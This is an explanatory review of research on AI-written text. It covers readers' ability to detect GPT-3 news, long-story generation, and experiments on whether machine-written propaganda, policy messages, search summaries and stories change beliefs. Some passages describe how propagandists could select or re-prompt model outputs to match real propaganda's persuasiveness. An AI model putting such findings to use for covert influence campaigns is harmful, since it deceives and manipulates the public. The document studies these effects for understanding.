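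In the comments, one reader complained that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting "2 long and bitter nuclear wars". Others noticed missing sources or contradictions but still found the story plausible. Several suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. In 2019 most people would not have thought of that, though they surely would today.

### Could readers spot GPT-3?

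GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. To test whether people could recognize machine-written articles, its developers took 25 headlines from the news site newser.com and had GPT-3 and several smaller models write an article of about 200 words for each. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 86% of the time when the generated articles came from a deliberately bad model, 76% with the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% with the largest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

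Earlier research had found that people detect machine-written text better when they see more of it, so the team repeated the test with longer articles based on 12 Reuters stories. These averaged 498 words, still only half the length of an op-ed. Accuracy was 88% for the bad model and again 52% for GPT-3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3 ran from 48% to 57%, so the extra 300 words might have helped readers a little, but not much.

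The article that fooled the most people was about a split in the United Methodist Church. Only 12% of those who gave an opinion identified it as machine-written. It wrongly described 1968 as the year of an earlier split, when two churches merged that year to form the denomination. Readers could have come away believing the error, but the test recorded only whether they thought a person or a machine had written the article.

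Williams and colleagues have since run a similar test with 13 models and 2,340 participants, using invented news stories and social media posts about British elections. Most of the models released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time.

### Why credibility is not persuasion

Zellers and colleagues measured credibility, and the GPT-3 team measured whether readers could detect machine authorship. Neither team asked readers what they believed about vaccines or Methodists before or after reading, or compared them with people who had read nothing. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, did ask about policy. Their readers rated the stories about as credible as real news, though partisanship affected the ratings. Reading the stories did "little to change individuals' policy views".

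This is not surprising, because readers can find an article credible without being persuaded by it. Someone can believe every word of a news story about a seized ship without learning anything about whether sanctions are a good idea. Many readers will also have made up their minds already. An Eastbrook resident who supports the lease because the town is short of money may accept the lead results and still support it.

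Readers don't always have to trust an article to be persuaded by it. A resident might distrust the campaign's article, check the council's website to prove it wrong, and find that the lease doesn't mention old pipes. He would turn against the lease but still rate the article untrustworthy. Fiction is a clearer example, since readers don't expect a novel about a poisoned town to be accurate, but it may still make them afraid of their tap water. Passing as human matters even less, at least for short policy messages. Gallegos and colleagues found that telling people an AI had written the message didn't significantly reduce its persuasiveness.

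A test of changed opinions would miss some effects. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain point out that the Russian campaign around the 2016 American election aimed more to entrench people's existing views than to change them. A flood of machine-written stories might also make people stop paying attention to news at all. Even so, credibility ratings are not a good substitute for measuring effects on opinion, which Goldstein and colleagues later did with propaganda written by GPT-3.

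### Planning before writing

While these tests used short articles, other researchers were trying to make models write longer texts. GPT-3 still repeated and contradicted itself over long passages. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) used it to produce stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words by imitating how a person might write them.

The system first has GPT-3 expand a one- or two-sentence premise into a setting, characters and a three-point outline. GPT-3 then writes the story in short passages. For each passage, software builds a new prompt from the relevant character descriptions, the outline so far, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the exact text of the previous passage. GPT-3 generates several continuations, and two smaller trained models help select the one that best fits the story and the outline. An editing step then checks each character's details against a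 running list and tries to correct contradictions.

The researchers compared the planned stories with stories from ordinary GPT-3, which continued its own text while the oldest part, including the premise, dropped out of its context window. Both methods used a window of 1,024 tokens, so neither had the advantage of a bigger one. Each method generated stories from 100 premises, and three crowdworkers judged each pair. They found a coherent plot in 60.0% of the planned stories and 45.7% of the others, and found 64.0% of the planned stories faithful to the premise, compared with 44.0% of the others. The planned stories were not significantly more interesting (54.3% against 45.0%).

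Planning and ranking drafts improved coherence the most. In separate comparisons, coherence fell from 63.3% to 46.7% without the plan and from 56.0% to 42.3% without the ranking. Removing the editing step made no clear difference, because the software was poor at finding contradictions. For example, one story introduces the heroine's great love as her best friend's boyfriend.

Some of these difficulties have since become much smaller. Today's leading models have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for a whole novel, so they no longer lose access to the opening after a page or two. But they may not use all of that text well. In NoCha, a 2024 test, models judged claims about novels correctly 59.8% of the time when a single passage contained the evidence, but only 41.6% of the time when they had to combine evidence from the whole book. Models have improved a great deal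 since then, so those scores should not be treated as current. NoCha also tested only reading, and writing a consistent novel may be easier or harder than checking one.

### What models can sustain in 2026

Current models can write coherent stories of several thousand words, and *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) examines how these differ from human ones. The researchers had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories averaging 4,753 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the plot jumps in time.

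| Feature of the story | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Emotion comes through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 28% | 7% |

A machine-written story about Eastbrook would probably follow one family from the first headache to the council vote, describe tight chests and the smell of metal, and end with the narrator explaining what it meant. A human author would be more likely to start at the funeral or give the mother a job at the water company.

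A classifier that used only questions about the narrative, and none about style, separated human from machine stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2%. This measure gives equal weight to both kinds of story, and 100% is perfect. When the researchers edited clichés and overwrought sentences out of 278 stories by Google's Gemini, the score fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 93.9%.

No readers rated the stories or answered questions about their beliefs, so these results don't show that the machine's stories were worse or less persuasive. A story that spells out its moral might get its message across better or annoy people. The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because the human stories had been good enough for a book, while the models worked from a reconstructed prompt. The measurements also depend on a model's reading of each story, though people agreed well with it on a sample of 240 answers.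 *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), which rechecks some of the features by hand, cautions that those labelled "perspective" do not fully capture who is telling a story or whose point of view limits what readers learn.

*The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) gives reasons why long fiction remains especially hard for models. A good plot turn should surprise readers when it comes and seem inevitable afterwards. Later events should change the meaning of earlier details, and the emotional movement has to work both within sentences and across the whole book. A model that writes from beginning to end has to settle chapter one before it has planned chapter twenty. Models do plan ahead a little. Researchers at Anthropic found that one model chose a rhyme word before writing the line that led up to it, but this is planning over only a line or two of verse.

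The argument is weaker against a system that outlines, drafts and revises, as a novelist does. Elkins accepts this, and reports early results from her laboratory's study of complete machine-written novels: the same model produced markedly different fiction depending on its instructions and working method. Training can matter too. Russell and colleagues cite a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which further training on literary books led readers to prefer a model's writing to that of expert human writers, though the study used excerpts, not whole novels. Liu and colleagues found that research on story generation still relies almost entirely on instructions and has no established method of training models for the task, so there is probably room for improvement.

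People are already selling machine-written books. Russell and colleagues report that detection software flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated, and that the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after a similar finding. Such software can be wrong, and it can't show how much a person planned, cut or rewrote. An experiment that gives readers a novel will therefore have to record how the novel was written, because a weak effect might be due to the working method rather than the model.

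## Do machine-written articles change what readers believe?

Early tests had shown that readers often find machine-written articles credible. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers also come to agree with such articles, using real propaganda for comparison. They took six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three articles of similar length on the topic of each. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021.

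The researchers summed up the main point of each original article in a one-sentence thesis. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Another was that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack to justify striking a Syrian air base. These are claims of fact, so the experiment mainly measured beliefs. Several of the six theses are false or debatable, and the researchers told participants at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources.

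Each participant first rated four randomly chosen theses without reading anything about them, then read one article on each of the two remaining topics and rated those theses too. Everyone was therefore in the comparison group for four topics and among the readers for the other two. The comparison ratings came first so that the articles could not affect them.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the thesis |
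|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, leaving out two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with edited instructions | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 with edited instructions, best article on each topic | 52.7% |

Reading one of GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 points for the original articles. The effect was similar across political parties and other social groups. It varied more between articles. One of GPT-3's texts about Syrian oil and two of its texts about the border wall were significantly less persuasive than the originals.

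### What the 19 points include

The comparison group read nothing, so the effect includes any influence of hearing a claim for the first time. Presumably few Americans already had a view on Saudi funding for the border wall. People who read a news story about it may agree that the claim is true simply because the story is their only information on the subject.

A campaign in Eastbrook could separate the effect of the claim from that of the article's arguments and style by adding a third group, which reads only the sentence "The lease does not require the company to replace old pipes". If 24% agreed with no text, 38% after the bare sentence and 43% after the whole article, the arguments and style would have added only five percentage points to the effect of the claim alone. Goldstein and colleagues had no such group, so their result can't show how much GPT-3's arguments and style contributed.

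If all 18 articles count equally, the averages in the table imply that about 27% of readers agreed after reading the two articles that missed the point ((18 × 43.5 − 16 × 45.6) / 2 = 26.7). That is close to the 24.4% among people who read nothing, so apparently readers had to read the claim itself, not just an article on the subject, to be persuaded. But two articles are a small sample, and agreement without an article varied by topic.

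*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) describes an experiment with a stricter comparison. Some participants read a misleading machine-written article, and others read a machine-written article with nothing misleading in it. The researchers then asked questions that required participants to draw inferences, to see whether they relied on the misinformation. This is a harder test than asking people whether they agree with a sentence they have just read.

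The articles were probably also more persuasive because their topics were obscure. Readers with no earlier opinion have no position to defend and know few facts they could use to object. Goldstein and colleagues suggest testing better-known issues and recording what readers already know.

### Editing, selecting and the 52.7%

A propagandist can choose which of a model's articles to publish. In one version of the test, a person read GPT-3's output and discarded the two articles that did not make the intended claim. In another, the researchers improved the instructions, as a fluent English speaker might. After either step, the difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that GPT-3 was then as persuasive as the originals, but they did not run an equivalence test, so a small difference in either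 direction remains possible.

The 52.7% is too high because the researchers used the same answers to choose the best article on each topic and to measure its effect. If the readers were divided evenly among the experiment's 42 articles, about 390 people read each one, and chance would shift an article's result by around 2.5 points. Picking the best of three equally good articles would then add about 2.1 points. But the winners were 6.3 points above the 46.4% average for articles with edited instructions, so most of their lead was probably real. A new group of readers might have put them at 51% or 52%.

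GPT-3's best articles would still beat the originals, but the comparison was uneven because GPT-3 had three attempts at each topic and the propagandists had one. If the researchers had found three originals per topic and kept the best, the figure for the human-written articles would have risen too. A propagandist who wanted to copy this result would also need test readers to find the most persuasive articles.

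### Did the thesis sentences favour GPT-3?

The researchers had to identify each original article's main point, which was sometimes hard because the articles made several. They used the same reading to instruct GPT-3 and to write the survey question. If they misread an original, GPT-3's articles would support exactly the statement in the survey, while the original would support a slightly different one.

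Goldstein and colleagues raise this problem, and in response they also asked readers whether the articles were trustworthy, were meant to report facts, were well written and seemed to be by a native English speaker. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on all four questions. Matching the originals was not a high standard, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy and 52.4% found them well written.

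This reply shows only that GPT-3's articles would not look out of place beside real propaganda. A well-written article can still fail to persuade, and the originals may have persuaded readers of points that the study did not measure. The problem is most serious for the 46.4% and 52.7% figures, because GPT-3's instructions in those conditions included the thesis sentence itself. For the 43.5% figure, the instructions used wording from the original article, so both texts started from the same words. The comparison with reading nothing is safer because it shows that GPT-3 could persuade readers of a chosen claim, regardless of who chose it.

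### Is the estimate a lower bound?

Goldstein and colleagues give two reasons why they may have underestimated how persuasive language models can be relative to human propagandists. Models were improving quickly, and participants read only one article on a topic, whereas a propagandist could use a model to expose people to many articles that tell the same story in different words.

The first reason is plausible. A current model would rarely miss the point of its instructions, which by itself should add the two points between 43.5% and 45.6%. There is also some evidence from conversations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) note that much of the research used models from the GPT-3 family, and they test chatbots based on models from 2025, which typically wrote about 614 words per conversation. These chatbots raised the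 share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no significant difference between chatbot and video. But conversations differ from articles in many ways, and in the 24-model comparison of short messages, greater size added little persuasiveness once models could argue coherently for the assigned side.

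Repetition could make propaganda more persuasive than the survey's estimate suggests, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it several times. But the survey also gave GPT-3 advantages that a propagandist lacks. Participants had agreed to read whatever appeared on the screen, and nobody contradicted it before they answered. Propagandists have since used language models at DC Weekly, a website with Russian links, where visitors could ignore the articles or look up the facts. So although the estimate may understate how well a model performs relative to a human propagandist, it isn't a lower bound on an article's effect on the public.

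### Policies that people already have opinions on

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022. Some participants read a message that GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 had written in favour of a policy, while a comparison group read a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

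| Policy | Average length, machine and human | Effect of machine's messages | Effect of human messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in public places | 189 and 158 words | 3.62 points | 3.36 points |
| Assault weapons ban | 285 and 242 words | 1.81 points | 2.35 points |
| One of four others, such as a carbon tax | 283 words, machine only | 3.15 points | Not tested |

All the effects are small but statistically significant. They don't depend on a single unusually persuasive text, because in each of the first two experiments the model wrote 50 messages and the human writers wrote another 50.

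Neither experiment found a significant difference between the machine-written and human-written messages. For the weapons ban, the human messages did 0.52 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.74 points better to 0.70 points worse. Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 23 to 25 times as likely if there was no difference as under the alternative they tested. This is stronger evidence of no difference than a non-significant result alone, although the ratio depends on how large a difference the alternative allows for.

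The human writers were ordinary people competing for a $100 prize, and may have been less persuasive than professionals. Their messages were also about a sixth shorter than the machine's. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's messages against those of human persuasion experts on 4,955 people. The model rivalled the experts overall and beat them on some issues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that models can match experts in static text.

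Bai and colleagues also tested whether people can pick out the more persuasive texts by judgment alone, as a propagandist without test readers would have to. In each of the first two experiments, 300 people read five machine-written messages and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. Across both experiments, the chosen messages moved readers 0.94 points more than the unselected ones, just short of significance (p = .052). People evidently find it easier to discard articles that miss the point, as in the propaganda experiment, than to tell a good argument from a slightly better one.

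The effect also varied between readers. In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, the machine-written messages moved strong Democrats about five points more than strong Republicans. That gap exceeds the average effect, so strong Republicans may hardly have moved. The messages also worked better on people who already supported the policy more, so part of their effect was to strengthen existing opinions.

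### Why 19 points in one experiment and 3 in another?

The results differ partly because the studies used different units. Goldstein and colleagues counted the people who agreed, while Bai and colleagues averaged how far people moved along a scale. On a five-step scale running from 0 to 100, moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" is a change of 25 points. If 19.1% of readers took that step and nobody else moved, the average would rise by only 4.8 points. The actual rise in the propaganda experiment was probably larger, because some people will have moved further or moved without crossing into agreement.

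The rest of the contrast probably arises because readers care more about some of their views than others. Most people can accept a new fact about sanctions without giving up anything important to them, whereas a gun owner who comes to favour a weapons ban has to change a view that may be part of his identity. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues fits this explanation. It concerned policies on which few people had firm views, and support for them moved by 9.74 points, well above any shift in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The experiment also used a later model and different messages, so the lack of firm views may not be the only cause of the larger shift.

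### When everyone has the same information

Readers in these experiments saw claims that the comparison groups did not. Xu, Dash and colleagues removed that difference in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). In April 2025 they showed 2,004 Americans an imitation page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Participants with the same topic saw the same 12 results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary was already on the page.

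Summaries of benefits made attitudes towards the product or practice more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. On a scale from 0 to 100, this would be about 8 points in each direction. People spent about as long on the page whether or not it had a summary, so extra reading time doesn't explain the effect. Hearing a claim for the first time can't fully explain it either, though some participants may have skipped the results and read only the summary.

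This is persuasion by selection, which the Millford article about water bills also used. Article writers select facts this way all the time, usually without showing readers the ones they left out.

The summaries had weaker effects on what people planned to do and which laws they supported. Summaries of harms shifted both by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Summaries of benefits also changed attitudes more among people who said they knew little about the topic, which supports the suspicion that people are easier to persuade on obscure topics. Summaries of harms showed no such pattern for attitudes. People rated their familiarity after seeing the page, which may have influenced their ratings.

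### Opinions written with a model's help

In the persuasion experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, run in June 2026, 7,996 British adults read paragraphs in which ordinary people gave their views on British politics. Most were about 100 to 150 words long. Each writer had written one paragraph alone. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had written another from the same writer's bullet points, which the writer could then edit. Every participant read two paragraphs of each kind on different issues, plus one on an unrelated subject such as lighthouses, and rated their agreement with each political proposal before and after reading.

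Paragraphs written with a model moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position, on a scale from 0 to 100, than paragraphs people wrote alone. This compares two kinds of persuasive text, so it can't be compared directly with effects measured against no text or a neutral one. Both kinds of text were good, and the difference between them is not negligible beside the total effects of 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues found.

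The average advantage of 1.41 points depends on the mix of paragraph pairs in the experiment, so it is not an estimate for a typical paragraph. An earlier group of readers had rated each paragraph and its writer on qualities such as clarity, confidence and extremity. The researchers then chose the 200 pairs in which the model had changed these impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least. The model's advantage was 2.87 points in the first set and was not significant in the second.

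The researchers attribute the models' advantage to a change in how the writer comes across. A simpler explanation is that some of the human paragraphs were poor. In the main study, the model changed readers' impressions most where the human writing was weakest. It made the least confident-sounding writers seem much more confident and hardly affected those who already sounded sure. A large change may therefore indicate a weak human paragraph, which almost any competent rewrite would beat. Readers also rated the models' paragraphs 23.4 points higher for informativeness, so better reasons may have persuaded them as much as a more confident tone did.

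### What seven studies can show

Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference between machine and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations in the machine's favour (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), but their 12 comparisons varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular case. They estimate that 76% of the variation reflects real differences and the rest chance. If all 12 comparisons were equally precise, the true differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, and a new comparison could easily favour the human by 0.2 standard deviations or the machine by 0.25. For scale, the entire effect of a search summary on attitudes in Xu and colleagues' experiment was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

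There are too few studies to say which circumstances favour which side. Neither the model, the subject nor the choice between text and conversation made a significant difference when tested separately. A calculation combining all three appeared to explain 82% of the variation between studies, but it also produced the odd result that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 once the other factors were held constant. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the calculation, which fitted six numbers to 12 data points, may have fitted noise. One of their two checks for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to reach print more often, found possible signs of it, while the other found no missing studies.

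There is even less evidence on articles. Three of the seven studies used conversations and four used static text, but only the propaganda experiment used news articles. Hölbling and colleagues list its texts as shorter than 200 words, although the originals ran to 308. They put Bai and colleagues' messages about assault weapons in the same category, but these averaged 242 words or more. Their data can't show whether longer texts favour machines or people.

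### No test of a full-length article

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have measured how a machine-written article or op-ed of 800 words or more changes what its readers believe. Searches of the main research databases found only studies that measured other outcomes. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had a model rewrite partisan news to see whether readers on the other side would trust it more and be more open to its perspective. Replacing emotive words with milder ones made no detectable difference to conservative readers, probably because they objected to the argument rather than the wording. *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news* (September 2026) had journalism students in China and Vietnam rate the quality of news articles without knowing who had written them.

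The longest texts in the belief and attitude experiments above were around 300 words long. Current models can easily write a full op-ed against the Eastbrook lease, but we can still only guess how many readers' minds it would change.

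## Do machine-written stories and scripts persuade?

A story can influence people without arguing for anything. The Eastbrook campaign could have a language model write a short story instead of an op-ed, about a woman named Nora who supports leasing her town's waterworks until she learns why her son keeps falling ill. The narrator would not have to mention Eastbrook or a council vote. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* traces the contrast between argument and story back to Aristotle, and notes that people long saw stories mainly as entertainment. Psychologists have since found that stories can change beliefs too, and some now compare machine-written stories with human ones.

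### How a story might change a belief

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story, makes stories persuasive. According to the summary of their work in *Single-exposure messages for child sexual abuse prevention*, transported readers move further towards the beliefs a story implies, raise fewer objections and think better of its main character. Whether the story is labelled fact or fiction makes little difference.

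One explanation is that counterarguing takes attention, and a reader following Nora into a hospital has little left for questioning whether lead really causes those symptoms. The story also gives him less to object to, because he can dispute the sentence "lead in tap water harms children" but not the fact that Nora's son is ill. He may also identify with Nora, taking on her point of view and goals for a while, even if he supports the lease. And a vivid scene can affect people somewhat as a real experience would. *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos* describes similar mechanisms, but also cites studies in which stories had no significant persuasive effect or the opposite of the expected one.

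Researchers measure transportation by asking readers how far they agree with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "I had a vivid mental image of the characters". To measure counterarguing, they can ask readers how often they disagreed with the story. Neither measure shows whether readers' beliefs have changed, for example whether Nora's readers now think old water pipes are more dangerous to children.

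Meta-analyses, including one by Braddock and Dillard, have found that human-written stories on average move beliefs and attitudes in the intended direction. Who tells the story also seems to matter. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) cite a meta-analysis of consumer research in which stories by other customers transported people more than stories by professionals, and did more to win them over to a brand. They suggest that readers expect a more realistic story from an author who has lived through something similar. A language model has never had a sick child, so the campaign might lose some of this advantage if readers knew that a model had written Nora's story.

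### ChatGPT's versions of published stories

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, compared machine-written and human-written stories in three preregistered experiments. The human stories came from earlier social science research and campaigns. Chu and Liu gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, descriptions of three of these stories from published studies and had it write its own versions. They told half of the more than 2,000 participants, sometimes falsely, that an AI had written the story.

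| Experiment | Transportation | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar | Lower with ChatGPT's story |
| 2 | Lower with ChatGPT's story | Similar |
| 3 | Similar | Lower with ChatGPT's story |

ChatGPT's stories often persuaded readers as much as human-written ones. Readers were less transported by ChatGPT's stories in only one of the three experiments, although Chu describes AI as still weaker than people at writing engaging stories in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. With so few pairs of stories, the difference in that one experiment may be due more to the particular story than to ChatGPT.

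The counterarguing results are harder to interpret. If objections were the main obstacle to persuasion, readers who raised fewer of them should have been easier to persuade. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluent and logical writing makes its stories seem true to life, while its lack of experience and creativity limits them. Alternatively, some readers may not have cared enough to object. A reader who found Nora's story gripping and one who only skimmed it might both report few objections, so a low counterarguing score is a good sign for a campaign only if transportation is high.

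The AI label reduced transportation, increased counterarguing and weakened the beliefs that the story supported. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* reports that people reacted badly to the label even when a person had written the story. Gallegos and colleagues found no loss of persuasiveness when they labelled policy messages, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that authorship matters more for stories.

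### A hundred students and ChatGPT

*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) avoided relying on a few texts. The researchers asked 100 German students to write an entertaining story of at most 400 words, each on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. The students had 50 minutes and no internet access. In September 2023 the researchers gave the same 100 topics to ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. The students' stories averaged 406 words and ChatGPT's 318. Each of 380 people then read one randomly chosen story and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers did not mention AI to them until the end.

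| Measure | Example of a statement or word to rate | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | "It was fun for me to read this text" | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation | "The text was thought provoking" | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | "Original" | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in transportation was significant, and barely so (p = .042). The students' advantage was 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41), so it could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

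The researchers then looked for features of the writing that might explain the gap in transportation. Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. Most of this difference came from "I", "me" and "my", which ChatGPT hardly used (0.2% of its words, compared with 2.8% of the students'). Each extra percentage point of pronouns was associated with a 0.07-point rise in transportation. Multiplying 0.07 by the difference in pronoun use, about 2.55 percentage points, gives 0.18, or roughly 70% of the 0.25-point gap in transportation.

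This calculation doesn't show that adding pronouns to a story would make it more absorbing. The researchers assigned stories at random, so differences between readers are unlikely to explain the result, but stories with many pronouns may also differ from the others in other ways. For example, a student who writes "I opened the shop at six" has chosen a narrator who can report her own thoughts, and probably has a particular woman in mind. A better test would change only "she" to "I" in the same story.

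Length might also explain part of the gap, because longer stories were slightly more absorbing and nearly all of them were by students. The researchers found no significant contribution from length, but their estimate of −0.15 points had an interval from −0.64 to 0.33, which includes both no contribution and the entire gap. Because so few of the longer stories were machine-written, the data contain little information for separating the effect of length from that of authorship. The instruction could have set a minimum length as well as a maximum.

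ChatGPT also used more words for positive emotions (5.5% of its words against 3.6%), but these had no significant relation to transportation, which is how absorbed readers were in the story.

### When readers prefer the machine's stories

Sears and Weisberg (2026) found the opposite in *Bot or not*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher for both quality and absorption. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports differences of 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Readers also gave higher ratings when they thought a person had written the story.

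The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | Machine author | Human authors | Stories compared | Transportation or absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Liu | GPT-4 | Authors of stories used in earlier research | Three pairs | Lower for the machine in one experiment, similar in two |
| Appel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Students with 50 minutes | 100 from each side, about 360 words on average | Lower for the machine |
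| Sears and Weisberg | ChatGPT | Human authors of three stories | Three from each side, short stories | Higher for the machine |

The oldest model did worst, and improvement in the models may be part of the reason, because later ones write much better than GPT-3.5. But Appel and colleagues point out that studies with newer models also disagree with one another. The skill of the human writers doesn't neatly explain the results either, since students working to a deadline should have been easy to beat. In another study that Appel and colleagues cite, by Raffloer and Green, readers enjoyed AI's romance and science fiction stories more than those by graduate students.

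Taste probably also matters. Il Foglio reports that the machine's texts were easier to understand, and the *StoryScope* comparison found that models more often have the narrator explain the theme. People reading for a few minutes in a paid survey may prefer this, but a novel's readers might tire of it by the third chapter. Length could therefore favour either human or machine writing. A story of 320 words has little room to draw readers in, while one of 5,000 words gives them time to notice that all the characters are learning the same lesson.

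Chance in the choice of stories may explain more of the disagreement than any of these. Suppose stories by the same kind of author differ in how absorbing they are, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. With three stories from each kind of author, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.16/3 + 0.16/3), or about 0.33 points, even with millions of readers. With 100 stories from each, it is about 0.06 points. Appel and colleagues found a gap of 0.25 points, which an experiment with six stories could easily have missed or reversed.

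These findings provide little evidence about persuasion, because a reader can love Nora's story, remember her for years and still vote for the lease. Of the three studies, only Chu and Liu's measured beliefs that the stories supported. A small difference in transportation also doesn't imply a noticeable difference in belief. If raising transportation by one standard deviation raised belief by 0.3 standard deviations, the gap of 0.21 between students and ChatGPT would produce a gap in belief of only about 0.06. An experiment would need nearly 4,000 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

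### Testimony from people who don't exist

The campaign might instead have Nora tell her own story in a letter to the local paper. A first-person account persuades in large part because readers assume that somebody lived through the events, and a language model can write hundreds of them in an afternoon.

Few experiments have tested how machine-written stories and scripts affect opinions. In the trial of machine-written letters from the future, parents felt more concern for others but did not consistently act differently. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* compared how much empathy people felt towards personal stories by humans and by ChatGPT. When software picked each story from a ready-made collection, people felt 0.24 standard deviations more empathy for the human stories. But when ChatGPT wrote a new story in response to one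 the reader had told about their own life, readers felt 0.47 standard deviations more empathy for it than for a human story from the collection.

The second comparison gave ChatGPT an advantage, since no human author had written for that particular reader. But it reflects a real difference, because a model can rewrite Nora as a nurse for one reader and a grandfather for the next, while a charity can't ask a survivor to rewrite her experience for every donor. The model's advantage disappeared when people knew who the author was. The study measured empathy, not persuasion.

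Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, made stories from real testimony. An American school district with about 50,000 students was redrawing its school zones, which angered or worried many residents. The researchers took 2,480 stories and personal experiences from what people had said in surveys and meetings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined a few related ones at a time into a story with a single first-person narrator. After people reviewed and edited the results, the district had 124 stories to share.

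The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment comparing machine-written stories made up mostly of experiences, such as events at school or on the way there, with stories made up mostly of opinions. The experience-heavy stories produced more respect and trust towards people with different views, but did not change participants' positions on diversity in education. Warmer feelings are therefore not reliable evidence of persuasion. The experiment is weaker evidence that stories can't change positions, because the researchers designed these stories to help neighbours understand each other, whereas a campaign would design its stories to persuade.

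Such composites can also mislead, even if every event in them took place. If one parent's son missed the bus for a month and another parent's daughter had panic attacks, a story that combines the two describes a family in more trouble than either real one. The researchers linked the stories to the original comments so that readers could check them. In four months of public use, only 12% of users opened any of these links.

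### Writing yourself into the story

The most detailed experiments on stories and policy attitudes make the reader the main character. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that people use to write about how their own lives might look if a policy problem came true. The person does much of the writing, so the result isn't static text.

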